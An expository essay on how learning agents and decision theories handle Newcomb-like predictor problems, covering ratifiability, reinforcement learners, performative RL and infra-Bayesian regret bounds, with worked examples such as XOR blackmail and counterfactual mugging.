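Being uncertain about one's own choice doesn't protect an agent as a hidden coin would. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) illustrates this with Carl, a causal decision theorist who follows a ratification procedure endorsed by James Joyce. Suppose survival is worth 1,000 to Carl and the journey to Aleppo costs 1. Carl deliberates until he thinks there is a 50.05% chance that he will stay, when staying and fleeing both seem to be worth 499.5. Someone offers him, for a price of 1, a random coin that would give him an even chance of escaping Death. Tossing it also seems to be worth 499.5 before the price, so Carl declines. But Death knows what Carl will do, so Carl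 dies. Causal theorists have replied that whatever the agent does in this problem will turn out to have been a mistake. That may be true of the two cities, but it doesn't explain why Carl should turn down the coin.

The even mix is ratifiable, so a value-based learner could in principle find it. An *ε-greedy* learner can't, because it takes the action with the higher estimate with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. With ε at 0.01, it earns about 0.2 a round. Death responds to each day's policy, which makes the learner almost certain to be in one particular city that day, even though it may well spend half its days in each city over the long run.

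A *softmax* learner does better because it can mix actions. It chooses each action with probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's estimated value divided by a "temperature". Lowering the temperature makes it favour the better action more strongly. Bell and colleagues tested such learners on a variant in which an agent that meets Death in Aleppo still gets 5. The best policy, which is also the only ratifiable one, is to flee with probability 2/3. They let the temperature in round n fall as 1/n^α and ran at least 20,000 trials of 5,000 rounds for each value of α. The learners found the best mix reliably if cooling was slow enough, and the curve of success rate against α had a sharp bend at α = 0.5. With faster cooling, a learner is more likely to settle on one action before its estimates have balanced.

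### Learners that never settle

Every Newcomblike process with continuous rewards has at least one ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. Bell and colleagues construct a "Repellor Problem" with three actions, in which the only ratifiable policy is to mix the actions evenly. Near the even mix, whichever action the agent already takes most gets an extra reward, so any small imbalance grows. Further away, each action's reward increases as the agent more often takes the next action in a cycle. They prove that a softmax learner whose temperature falls slowly will almost surely never converge.

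They suspect the same of loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where they have simulations but no proof. A learner that mostly plays rock finds that paper does well, then switches to paper and finds that scissors does well. In five runs with ε at 0.01, the ε-greedy learners kept cycling through the moves, and each cycle took longer than the last. A cycling learner loses only about 0.09 a round on average, because at any moment it and its opponent each play one move 99% of the time. If it settled on the ratifiable policy, it would lose 3 a round.

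An ε-greedy learner can also benefit from not settling on one action when it faces the probability predictor in Newcomb's problem. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the learner averages all past payoffs for each action. While it favours one-boxing, its probability p of one-boxing is 0.9, so one-boxing pays 9 on average and two-boxing pays 10. Its occasional trials of two-boxing gradually raise that action's average above 9, and it switches. Then p drops to 0.1 and two-boxing pays only 2, so the learner switches back almost immediately. A payoff of 2 is 7 below the average for one-boxing, and it takes seven trials at 10 to make up for it, so the learner one-boxes most of the time for about 70 rounds before it switches again. It earns about 9 a round. A learner that started out favouring two-boxing would continue to do so, because two-boxing would pay 2 and one-boxing 1, and it would earn 1.9 a round on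 average.

This doesn't contradict the convergence theorem, which only limits where a policy can settle. Bell and colleagues also prove that if a learner's exploration fades, any actions it keeps taking in a lasting share of rounds must earn equal rewards when always taken. Always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 1, so if the shares settle, the learner must end up taking one action in nearly all rounds, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Whether a value-based learner one-boxes against the probability predictor can therefore depend on how it explores and where it starts.

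### Searching over policies

An agent can avoid the problem by choosing p instead of an act. Suppose it uses p = 0.4 for 100 rounds and p = 0.6 for the next 100. Against the probability predictor, it can expect to average 4.6 and then 6.4, so raising p by 0.2 gains 1.8. Chance variation in the payoffs gives this difference a standard error of about 0.7, so 200 rounds will usually show the agent whether to raise or lower p. It has to record p as well as the payoff. The usual hypotheses in reinforcement learning leave p out, which helps to explain why Kosoy thinks the rule is hard to discover.

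Some methods that adjust the policy directly still go wrong. *Policy-gradient* methods repeatedly change a policy in the direction that seems to raise its reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the standard formula has no term for the policy's effect on how the environment works, because it assumes there is none. In Newcomb's problem, the formula gives the rate at which reward changes with p as the difference between the values of the two actions, 10p − (10p + 1) = −1. The missing term, the effect of p on the contents of the box, is 10. The true rate is therefore 9, and the standard method moves p in the wrong direction.

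The same difficulty arises in performative reinforcement learning, which grew out of work on predictions that change what they predict. The usual method is to deploy a policy, find the best policy for the resulting environment, deploy that one and repeat. If this process stops, the final policy is the best one for the environment it creates, much like a ratifiable policy. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that starts by one-boxing finds the opaque box full and switches to two-boxing, then finds the box empty and keeps two-boxing.

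Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, propose an algorithm that changes the policy slightly in random directions, measures the reward of each changed policy in the environment it brings about, and moves the policy in the direction estimated to increase reward. They prove that the algorithm gets close to the best policy, as judged by reward plus a bonus for randomising, after a number of measurements that grows roughly as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the acceptable error. Halving the acceptable error therefore takes about 16 times as many measurements. The proof requires an environment that changes smoothly with the policy, an agent that visits every state often enough, and a bonus that is large relative to how strongly the environment reacts. The last condition excludes many sharp reactions, although the algorithm outperformed repeated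 retraining in their simulation.

All of these methods need the environment to respond to each trial policy during its trial. The engineer who randomised a self-driving car's style each morning didn't get this feedback, because a fair test of careful driving would have to last until other drivers noticed it. A predictor that reads the agent's program once, before the first round, poses a harder problem. It fills the box at the same rate whether the agent is trying p = 0.4 or p = 0.6, so the comparison will favour 0.4, since the agent takes the clear box more often at that setting.

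If the agent already knows the predictor's rule, it can compare policies by calculation. Aryal and colleagues give their infra-Bayesian agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy α, so it has nothing to learn. When the agent one-boxes with probability p, the predictor expects one-boxing with probability (2α − 1)p + 1 − α. Raising p then changes the average reward at a rate of 10(2α − 1) − 1, which is positive when α is above 0.55, so the agent one-boxes above that accuracy.

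### Plans, contracts and rewards

Comparing policies gets more complicated when the agent makes several choices in a row. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) study an agent that alternates between acting and observing in a world whose hidden state contains information about the agent. The agent has a model of this world from the start.

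*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes two natural ways to extend evidential theory to a series of actions. The agent can treat either its next action or its whole remaining policy as evidence, and the two methods can lead to different choices. Suppose a parasite makes people want to pet cats. The agent may later meet a kitten, but it can first pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. An agent that conditions on its whole policy takes the fact that it would not pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it skips the doctor. An agent that conditions only on its next action does not have that evidence yet, so it goes to the doctor.

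Causal decision theory extends to sequential decisions in only one way. Everitt and colleagues prove that intervening on the whole future policy gives the same prediction for the next observation as intervening on the next action, because later interventions provide no evidence about the hidden state. In their model, the hidden state includes the predictor's guess, which the agent's interventions can't change. In a Newcomblike process, by contrast, setting p changes how often the box is full.

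Conditioning on a whole policy doesn't let an evidential agent commit itself, because each later choice in a plan still has to be the best one when the agent makes it. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent refuse to look, because they know they would take both boxes once they had seen the contents.

In another variant, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. If the predictor hasn't yet made its prediction, the causal agent signs and ends up with $700,000 instead of $1,000. The contract works because it makes one-boxing ratifiable, since the penalty is larger than the extra $1,000 from taking both boxes. A penalty also works on a value-based learner facing the probability predictor. With a penalty of 2 for two-boxing, two-boxing yields 10p − 1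 and one-boxing still yields 10p. The learner then moves towards p = 1 and incurs the penalty only when it explores.

The person who sets the rewards can therefore influence which policy a learner settles on, sometimes without meaning to. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, considers an agent that maximises a score from an overseer. If the overseer can see how much money the agent earned, the agent's decision theory determines what it does. If the overseer sees only the act and has to estimate the earnings, the overseer's decision theory does. With the payoffs used here and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, an evidential overseer would score one-boxing at 9 and two-boxing at 2. A causal overseer who thought the box equally likely to be full or empty would score them at 5 and 6. Oesterheld does not discuss learning, but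 a learner that came to choose whichever act scored higher would one-box for the evidential overseer and two-box for the causal one.

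## Learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Most guarantees for learning in reactive environments assume *realizability*, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. In the AXRP interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy explained why this assumption fails when the environment contains a predictor or an equal of the learner. An agent has to calculate with all of its hypotheses, so each must be easier to compute than the agent itself, which rules out a complete model of the agent. A perfect self-model would also be paradoxical, because an agent that looked up a prediction of its own action could do the opposite. Kosoy concludes that an agent can't predict whatever is predicting it, and therefore treats predictor problems as a special case of non-realizability.

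### How a Bayesian becomes certain of something false

Suppose the left button always pays $0.80. The right button pays $1 or nothing, and another person uses a rule too complicated for the agent to represent to decide which. The agent considers only two possibilities, that the right button pays 90% of the time or 10% of the time, and starts out thinking them equally likely. In fact, the right button pays 65% of the time.

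Each payment multiplies the odds of the 90% hypothesis against the 10% hypothesis by 9, and each failure divides them by 9. If 20 trial presses bring 13 payments, the odds are 9⁶ to 1, or about 530,000 to 1. After 100 presses and 65 payments, they are about 4 × 10²⁸ to 1. The agent keeps pressing the right button, expecting $0.90 a round but getting $0.65, although the left button would pay $0.80. A button that pays 90% of the time would almost never pay only 65 times in 100, so the agent has strong evidence against the 90% hypothesis. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses with each other, and the 10% hypothesis fits the evidence even worse.

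Adding 65% to the list would fix this example. But a person who reacts to the agent may not follow any fixed rate, or any rule simple enough to go on the list. Kosoy points out that without realizability, Bayesian forecasts are not guaranteed in general to approach the truth. Some results still hold if the environment is *ergodic*, meaning roughly that it settles into a fixed statistical pattern. Kosoy considers this unrealistic too. Physical systems settle down this way at thermal equilibrium, but the interesting things happen before they reach it.

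### Describing only part of the world

Kosoy's alternative is to let a hypothesis cover some regularities and leave everything else open. For example, every second bit in an endless sequence might be 0, while the others follow no pattern that the agent could compute. A person would soon notice the zeros and form no opinion about the rest. A single probability distribution can't leave the other bits open, because it has to give a probability to every bit. The agent can instead use a credal set, which here contains every distribution under which every second bit is certain to be 0. Economists and statisticians had long used such sets under the name *imprecise probability*.

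Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't just average over all the distributions in the set. Kosoy answered that the average is a single distribution, which again makes definite predictions about the unpredictable bits. The agent must be able to compute this distribution, so it is in effect certain, wrongly, that the whole world is simple enough for it to compute.

The example is a weaker objection to Bayesianism than it seems, because a forecaster using the Solomonoff prior, which gives every computable sequence some probability and favours simple ones, becomes nearly certain of the zeros whatever the other bits are. Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, cites a 2011 theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane for this result. The 2011 work did not settle what happens if the regular bits are 0 only 80% of the time, and Matolcsi was unsure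 whether the result also holds for agents whose actions might affect what they see. The case for partial hypotheses therefore depends more on decision problems than on forecasting.

The idea is older than infra-Bayesianism. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) described a method of forecasting from a countable list of credal sets. If any set on the list contains the true distribution, the forecasts converge to that set. Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who writes as Diffractor, then extended the approach to agents that act, and presented infra-Bayesianism in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020).

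### From intervals to a choice

Aryal and colleagues give an example with two slot-machine arms. In each round, an arm pays 1 with some probability and otherwise nothing. The agent knows only that this probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7 for arm 1 and between 0.4 and 0.8 for arm 2. An unknown, possibly hostile mechanism may choose new probabilities within these limits every round.

The worst-case expected reward of an action is the lowest expected reward under any distribution in its credal set Ψ:

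E_Ψ[r] = min over μ in Ψ of E_μ[r]

A maximin agent picks the action for which this number is highest.

| | Arm 1 | Arm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible probability of a reward | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
| Worst-case expected reward | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Expected reward if all values are equally likely | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Largest possible shortfall from the other arm | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The maximin agent therefore takes arm 2, which guarantees an average of 0.4. Its regret is measured against what the hypothesis guarantees rather than what the best action would have earned, so over T rounds it is 0.4T minus the agent's expected reward. If arm 2 actually pays 0.6, the regret is −0.2T. If arm 1 pays 0.7 and arm 2 pays 0.4, the regret is zero, although the agent earns 0.3 less per round than it would have with arm 1.

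Aryal and colleagues compare this agent with Bayesians who are each certain of one corner of the allowed region, some of whom take arm 1 and risk the larger shortfall. They acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also take arm 2. Maximin also does not minimise the worst possible shortfall from the better arm. Always taking arm 2 can fall short by 0.3 a round, whereas an agent that took arm 2 with probability 5/8 and arm 1 otherwise would never fall short by more than 0.19 a round on average, though its guaranteed reward would be lower.

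With a single hypothesis, the agent has nothing to learn. It will stay with arm 2 even if arm 1 has paid more for a thousand rounds, because an adversary might be luring it into switching. Learning requires several partial hypotheses. Suppose the agent also considers the hypothesis that arm 1 always pays with probability at least 0.6. If this is true too, the agent can have low regret against both hypotheses only by averaging about 0.6. It should therefore try arm 1 for a while and go back to arm 2 if the average falls clearly below 0.6. An adversary gains little by making arm 1 look good, because as long as the arm pays 0.6 on average, the agent gets what the hypothesis guarantees.

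How much a hypothesis can guarantee depends on what counts as an action. Against tit-for-tat, defecting has the better worst case in a single round, so a maximin agent that considers only single rounds will defect forever and have no regret. If an action is a block of ten rounds, cooperating has the better worst case, so the same agent cooperates. Worst-case reasoning does not make up for hypotheses that leave out the relevant reaction.

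### Keeping to a plan

New evidence creates a difficulty for agents with credal sets that ordinary Bayesians don't have. Daniel Ellsberg's famous urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone will draw a ball, and the agent will name red or black. The agent wins $1 if the ball is yellow or the colour it named. Naming red wins with probability 1/3 in the worst case, in which no ball is yellow. Naming black wins with probability 2/3 whatever the proportion, so the agent plans to name black.

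Before the agent speaks, it learns that the ball is not yellow. If it applies Bayes' rule to each distribution in the set, the probability of red lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent abandons its plan, even though it made the plan for exactly this situation.

An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the reversal by keeping track of what it would have won on the branches that the evidence has ruled out. According to Aryal and colleagues, the agent keeps each distribution's remaining probabilities, without rescaling them at first, and adds a term for the expected reward on the other branches. If y is the probability of yellow, naming red is then worth 1/3 + y, which is 1/3 at worst, and naming black is worth (2/3 − y) + y = 2/3, so the agent names black as planned. Kosoy told Filan that infra-Bayesianism goes beyond plain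 credal sets because it needs a consistent way to update.

### A general regret bound

In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) work out how fast an agent can learn from partial hypotheses. In each round, the agent chooses an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns to each action *a* a credal set M(a) of distributions over observations. The environment may use a different distribution from the set each round, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. An action can also be a policy for a whole episode, so the framework includes episodic reinforcement learning.

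Let f(a) be the worst-case expected reward of action *a* under M. The regret of a learning algorithm against M is

max over environments consistent with M of (T · maxₐ f(a) − expected total reward)

Several models can be true at once, and an algorithm with low regret against all of them earns at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. In some environments of this kind, regret measured against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of an episode, so Appel and Kosoy don't use that comparison.

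The relevant problems are partly predictable. A household robot can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move, but not for how people behave, especially if they change their behaviour after dealing with the robot. A self-driving car can predict much of the traffic around it from physics and common habits, but not which objects will come into its sensors' range. An investment program may face traders who study its past trades to profit from them.

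The main theorem bounds the regret of an algorithm that first estimates what each action would lead to and then picks actions in light of the estimate:

regret ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T)

Here β bounds the total error of the estimates and α bounds the total amount by which they overstate the reward, each with probability at least 1 − δ. The term dec(ε) is a version of the *decision-estimation coefficient*, which Foster and colleagues had introduced for ordinary models. Roughly, it measures how much reward per round an agent that chooses its actions as well as possible could still miss under models that those actions hardly distinguish from its current estimate. In the two-arm example, an agent that never pulls arm 1 can't find out whether that arm yields at least 0.6, and so might be missing 0.2 a round. Occasionally pulling arm 1 reduces this risk but can sacrifice reward,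 and the coefficient reflects the best compromise.

The estimates come from an imaginary prediction market. Each model corresponds to a bettor who profits if the model is true and the market's odds conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep winning for long, so the odds can't conflict with a true model for long. Appel and Kosoy also need a bettor who profits whenever the market overestimates the reward, because an estimate can be too high without contradicting a true model. If an arm is certain to yield at least 0.7 and actually yields 0.8, an estimate of 0.9 fits the model but still misleads the agent. *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, which announces these results, connects the market to Garrabrant induction, a method of assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements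 through trading.

For a finite number N of models, β is at most ln(2N/δ), and α is at most √T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))). With 1,000 models, a million rounds and δ equal to one in a million, β is about 21 and ε is about 0.0046. If dec(ε) were equal to ε, the bound would be about 16,000, or 0.016 per round.

How hard the problem is depends largely on how fast the coefficient shrinks. If it shrinks in proportion to ε, regret is of order √T, apart from estimation error. If it shrinks only as √ε, the upper bound is T^(3/4) and the lower bound is √T. Despite this gap, the bounds separate problems where some algorithm can keep regret to order T^q for some q below 1 from problems where none can, such as those where the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

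Appel and Kosoy apply the theorem to *robust Markov decision processes*, in which each state and action leads to a credal set of next states and rewards. For S states, A actions and episodes of H steps, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT), up to logarithmic factors, where T now counts episodes. The best earlier bound was of order H²(SAT²)^(1/3), but one factor of H came from a different scale for rewards. Without that factor, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is lower only after about S⁷ × A episodes, which is 40 million for 10 states and 4 actions. They also improve a regret bound for bandits with linear structure, which now grows linearly rather than quadratically with the dimension of the model class. The algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one could achieve regret of order √T in robust Markov decision processes.

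The theorem's bound holds even when there are traps, but it doesn't protect the agent from them. In the earlier example with two buttons, the first press determined all later rewards. Either button may give a reward of 0 in a later round, so a true model of a single round can't guarantee more than 0 for either. An agent that first presses the wrong button and gets nothing from then on therefore has no regret against such a model.

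### Experiments with a trapped arm

Aryal and colleagues built what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems in which the state doesn't change. As a check, they gave it a single ordinary prior, and it made exactly the same choices as a Bayesian agent.

The main test again has two arms. One gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky, and in a risky world the 0.7 arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky. The infra-Bayesian agent instead considers the worse of the two cases, without assigning them probabilities, but it uses ordinary probabilities for which arm is which.

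| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.015 | 0.4 |

Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows everything about its world. A greedy agent always takes the action that currently looks best. Aryal and colleagues also tried *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts on it. With the bad prior, it hardly helped, and the catastrophe rate was 0.645.

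A Bayesian with an accurate prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent in risky worlds, so the advantage comes entirely from the bad prior. The prior also had to be very bad for the Bayesian to do worse. The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which each pull of the better-paying arm has a 1% chance of catastrophe in a risky world. Pulling that arm gains 0.4 a round in a safe world and loses 9.6 a round on average in a risky one. A Bayesian who knows which arm is which will therefore avoid the better-paying arm if the probability of a risky world is above 4%. The Bayesian that failed had a prior of 1% when 99% of worlds were risky. A prior of 10% would also have been far from the truth, but it would have led to the cautious choice.

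In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution led it to take the worse arm nearly every time, which explains its regret of almost 0.4 a round. The better arm would have given about 0.3 more reward per round on average, even after allowing for the rare catastrophes. The agent doesn't correct its mistake, because it avoids the arm that could show whether the world is safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that its regret still grows linearly. Choosing to treat a danger as unquantifiable is therefore a substantive judgment, much like choosing a prior.

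### How strong are the guarantees?

Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism under Kosoy's mentorship, thinks its guarantees improve on classical ones but are still weak. To see the weakness of the classical guarantees, suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 in each round. Action X always gives a reward of 1 and action Y always gives 0 (Matolcsi's version uses losses instead of rewards). Consider a policy that plays Y as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches to X forever once the pattern breaks. If every hypothesis is an ordinary bandit, this policy has low regret under all of them. When 0 and 1 are equally likely, its total regret is only 2 on average. But if the observations actually alternate forever, the policy never gets any reward.

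Credal sets don't automatically prevent this. Suppose the agent also loses 10 whenever a 1 occurs, and each hypothesis gives a range for the probability of a 1. An adversary able to keep the alternation going could do more harm by producing a 1 every time. The alternating pattern is therefore never the worst case, and the foolish policy still has low regret.

Richer hypotheses can rule out some mistakes of this kind. Consider the sequence with a 1 at every *square-free* position, meaning one not divisible by 4, 9 or any other square above 1. Suppose a policy plays Y while it sees this sequence. One partial hypothesis is that every fourth and every ninth bit is 0 and the others can be anything. An adversary who obeys it could put a 1 at two thirds of the positions. The square-free sequence has a 1 at only about 61% of them, which reduces the agent's loss by about 0.59 a round, but the agent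 responds by playing Y, which adds 1 a round. Although incomplete, the hypothesis describes the sequence closely enough that playing the sequence is worthwhile for the adversary, so an agent with low regret under this hypothesis can't have that weakness.

Matolcsi doubts that a class of hypotheses small enough for a realistic agent would include a close enough approximation of every environment the agent might meet. When no hypothesis is close enough, the agent may forget what it seems to have learned. Suppose it has learned that a hot stove burns its hand, and then several good things happen that none of its hypotheses explain. It is now doing better than any of them guarantees, so it could touch the stove again and still have no regret. Similarly, in the interval bandit, an agent that earns 0.6 a round when its hypothesis guarantees 0.4 can waste 0.2 a round without violating any bound.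 The 2025 theorem uses the same kind of regret and does not solve this problem.

One proposed remedy is to add hypotheses under which the agent loses at most some average amount from everything unrelated to the stove. Matolcsi objects that such a hypothesis has to specify a period for the average. An environment with longer and longer runs of good and bad luck would refute the hypothesis for any fixed period. An average over the agent's whole life would depend on its time discount γ, and hypotheses that depend on γ can make learning impossible. For example, a stove might burn the agent 1/(2(1 − γ)) times and then turn things to gold. However patient the agent is, testing this hypothesis takes about half its effective lifetime. At γ = 0.99, that means 50 burns in a lifetime of about 100 rounds.

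Kosoy first replied, in the comments on Matolcsi's post, that the agent touches the stove to explore. People who played with chemicals may have looked just as foolish, but their experiments led to fertilisers and medicines. Kosoy also thinks a rich and manageable prior probably exists. A version of the Solomonoff prior with limits on computation would nearly qualify, but it still takes too much computing, and the success of deep learning suggests that simple algorithms can work across many domains.

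Matolcsi answered that the agent in the story has finished exploring and has been burned many times, so a change in the weather shouldn't remove the guarantee that it will leave the stove alone. Kosoy conceded that a regret bound doesn't provide this guarantee, but argued that natural algorithms would behave sensibly anyway. Such an algorithm occasionally picks a hypothesis that still seems plausible and follows the best policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if some plausible hypothesis made that worthwhile. This is a reasonable defence of particular algorithms, but it relies on how they choose policies rather than on the regret bound.

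Kosoy then tried requiring the agent to converge to a policy that stays optimal when a little noise is added to the hypothesis. This stricter requirement fails when several hypotheses are true at once, because there may be no single policy that is optimal for all of them. Assuming that the environment ignores the agent's actions might help, but Kosoy guessed that this would work only if the agent could randomise without the adversary seeing the result, and such hidden randomness would exclude at least some predictor problems. Kosoy tentatively concluded that an agent with rich enough hypotheses may never finish learning that the stove is bad, because touching it might always bring some benefit, either through ordinary causes or through something that predicts the agent's actions.

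## Which predictor problems a learner can solve

An infra-Bayesian agent can hold a partial hypothesis about a predictor, just as it can about a slot machine. In a large class of predictor problems, an agent that has the right hypothesis and cares enough about the future will do about as well as any policy could. This class excludes one well-known puzzle, and people disagree about whether the theory or the puzzle is flawed.

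Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* presents the mathematics most clearly. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy now recommend it instead of their own 2020 introduction, which uses obsolete notation.

### Putting the prediction in the hidden state

Suppose an agent faces the same predictor problem round after round. Gelb describes the problem by a function ν, which takes the policy the predictor expects in the current round and the agent's observations so far in that round, and returns a set of probabilities for the next observation. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, ν assigns probability 1 to $1,000,000 if the predictor expects the agent to take one box, and probability 1 to $1,000 if it expects the agent to take both.

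The agent can't use ν directly, because its hypotheses are about what follows its actions, and ν depends on a prediction it never sees. Gelb therefore puts the predicted policy, π′, into the hidden state of the world:

1. At the start of a round, π′ could be any policy, and the agent has no probabilities for which one it is.
2. If the agent acts as π′ prescribes, the next observation has the probabilities that ν gives for π′.
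3. If the agent does anything else, every continuation has probability zero.
4. At the end of the round, the next prediction could again be anything.

In symbols, if o stands for the agent's observations so far in the round and a for its action,

P(next observation | π′, o, a) = ν(π′, o) if a = π′(o), and 0 otherwise

The probabilities of all the outcomes can therefore add up to less than 1. The missing part is the probability of a logical contradiction, in which a perfect predictor turns out to be wrong. An ordinary credal set contains only distributions that add up to 1, so this model needs a more general, "fuzzy" kind of set.

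The agent judges a policy by its worst case over all predictions. Gelb uses losses between 0 and 1, which become rewards here when subtracted from 1. Missing probability adds nothing to the expected loss, so in terms of rewards a contradiction counts as the best possible outcome. Let θ(x) be the probability of reaching outcome x without a contradiction when the agent follows π and the predictor expects π′. Over a single round, the guaranteed reward of π is

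W(π) = min over π′ of [ Σ θ(x) · r(x) + 1 − Σ θ(x) ]

In Newcomb's problem, let $1,000,000 count as 1 and $1,000 as 0. A choice that contradicts the prediction also counts as 1. The agent therefore takes one box, which guarantees 1, because taking both guarantees only 0. An imaginary adversary choosing the prediction would gain nothing from a false one, so the worst case is always a correct prediction.

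Kosoy's earlier translation used an infinite reward instead. Kosoy explained to Filan that the reward is infinite because, if nothing can happen after an action, the agent's worst case is the minimum over an empty set, which is infinite by convention. Gelb's contradictions are worth only as much as the best ordinary outcome. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory*, which develops the infinite version, points out that a finite bonus can be too small to rule out false predictions about situations that are very unlikely or far in the future. A finite bonus can therefore be enough over many rounds when it isn't enough in one.

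For Newcomb's problem alone, the designer could get the same answer more simply by crossing out the cases in which the prediction is false and comparing the ones that remain. An evidential theorist who is certain that the predictor is right gets the same result. But a learner doesn't know in advance that it faces a predictor, so it needs hypotheses about predictors in the same form as its other hypotheses to consider them together. Kosoy's case for the approach also rests on other problems, in which both ordinary reinforcement learners and evidential theorists fail.

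### Blackmail and a coin toss

In *XOR blackmail*, named after the logical operation "exclusive or", the agent's house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether there are termites and can predict the agent perfectly. The blackmailer sends a letter asking for $1,000 if and only if exactly one of these statements is true:

- There are no termites, and the agent will pay.
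- There are termites, and the agent will not pay.

An agent that always pays gets the letter whenever its house has no termites, which is 99% of rounds. It pays $1,000 each time, which does nothing to prevent the termites in the other 1%, so it loses $10,990 a round on average. An agent that always refuses gets the letter only when it has termites, and loses $10,000 a round on average.

An evidential theorist who receives the letter pays, because paying would be conclusive evidence that the house is sound. A causal theorist refuses. A learner that averages the results of each response to the letter also learns to pay, because each payment has cost it $1,000 and each refusal has come with $1 million of damage.

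Causal and evidential decision theorists both do badly in *counterfactual mugging*. A perfect predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 a round on average, while refusing earns nothing. But once the coin has landed heads, paying brings no benefit in that round. A learner that averages the results of each action will find that paying yields −$100 and refusing yields $0, so it will learn to refuse.

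The table gives the rewards in Gelb's model, scaled so that each problem's worst outcome is 0 and its best is 1.

| Problem | Policy | If the prediction is correct | If the prediction is false | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | Take one box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Newcomb's problem | Take both boxes | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| XOR blackmail | Pay | 0.98901 | 1 | 0.98901 |
| XOR blackmail | Refuse | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
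| Counterfactual mugging | Pay | 0.5 | 0.505 | 0.5 |
| Counterfactual mugging | Refuse | 0.0099 | 1 | 0.0099 |

In XOR blackmail, these guarantees correspond to expected losses of 0.01099 for paying and 0.01 for refusing, so the agent refuses. In counterfactual mugging, the expected losses are 0.5 for paying and about 0.99 for refusing, so the agent pays.

The 0.505 comes from a partial contradiction, where the agent contradicts the prediction only on heads. The agent's policy is to pay, but the predictor expects it to refuse. On heads, the agent pays, and this contradiction counts as 1. On tails, it gets nothing, which counts as 0.0099 because $0 is slightly better than losing $100. The average is 0.505, which is a little better for the agent than a correct prediction, so a correct prediction is still the worst case.

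### What changed after 2019

Kosoy had already handled XOR blackmail in the 2019 discussion under Finnveden's essay, using a simpler partial hypothesis that termites appear in 1% of rounds whatever the agent does. This hypothesis doesn't specify when letters arrive, but under it an agent who always refuses to pay will lose at most $10,000 per round on average.

The agent's experience also fits a rival hypothesis, that paying the blackmailer prevents termites. But the agent can pay only if a letter comes, and the hypothesis does not specify whether one will. In the worst case, the agent gets termites without getting a letter, so the hypothesis guarantees nothing better than a loss of $1 million. A successful learner has to match the best guarantee among its true hypotheses, and this guarantee is too weak to affect what the learner does.

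Kosoy thought counterfactual mugging was different. What happens on tails depends on what the agent would have done on heads, and no hypothesis in the class could express that dependence. Kosoy also found it unclear how any agent could learn about the dependence from experience, since a round in which the coin lands tails contains no record of what the agent would have done on heads.

Kosoy suggested letting the agent commit itself in advance. Committing is an action, so the agent could commit to paying in some rounds and not in others, and compare how often it got the $10,000 in each case. Demski worried that an agent might permanently harm itself by making foolish commitments before it knew much about the world. Kosoy replied that commitments would have to expire after a finite time.

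In Gelb's model, the agent doesn't need to announce a commitment. The hidden state contains a complete predicted policy, so the payout on tails can depend on what the predictor expects the agent to do on heads. The agent can't observe the prediction, but if it always pays, a false prediction leads to a contradiction whenever the coin lands heads. The chance that ten false predictions in a row all avoid contradiction is less than one in a thousand. The fuzzy sets are essential because a single false prediction leads to a contradiction only half the time.

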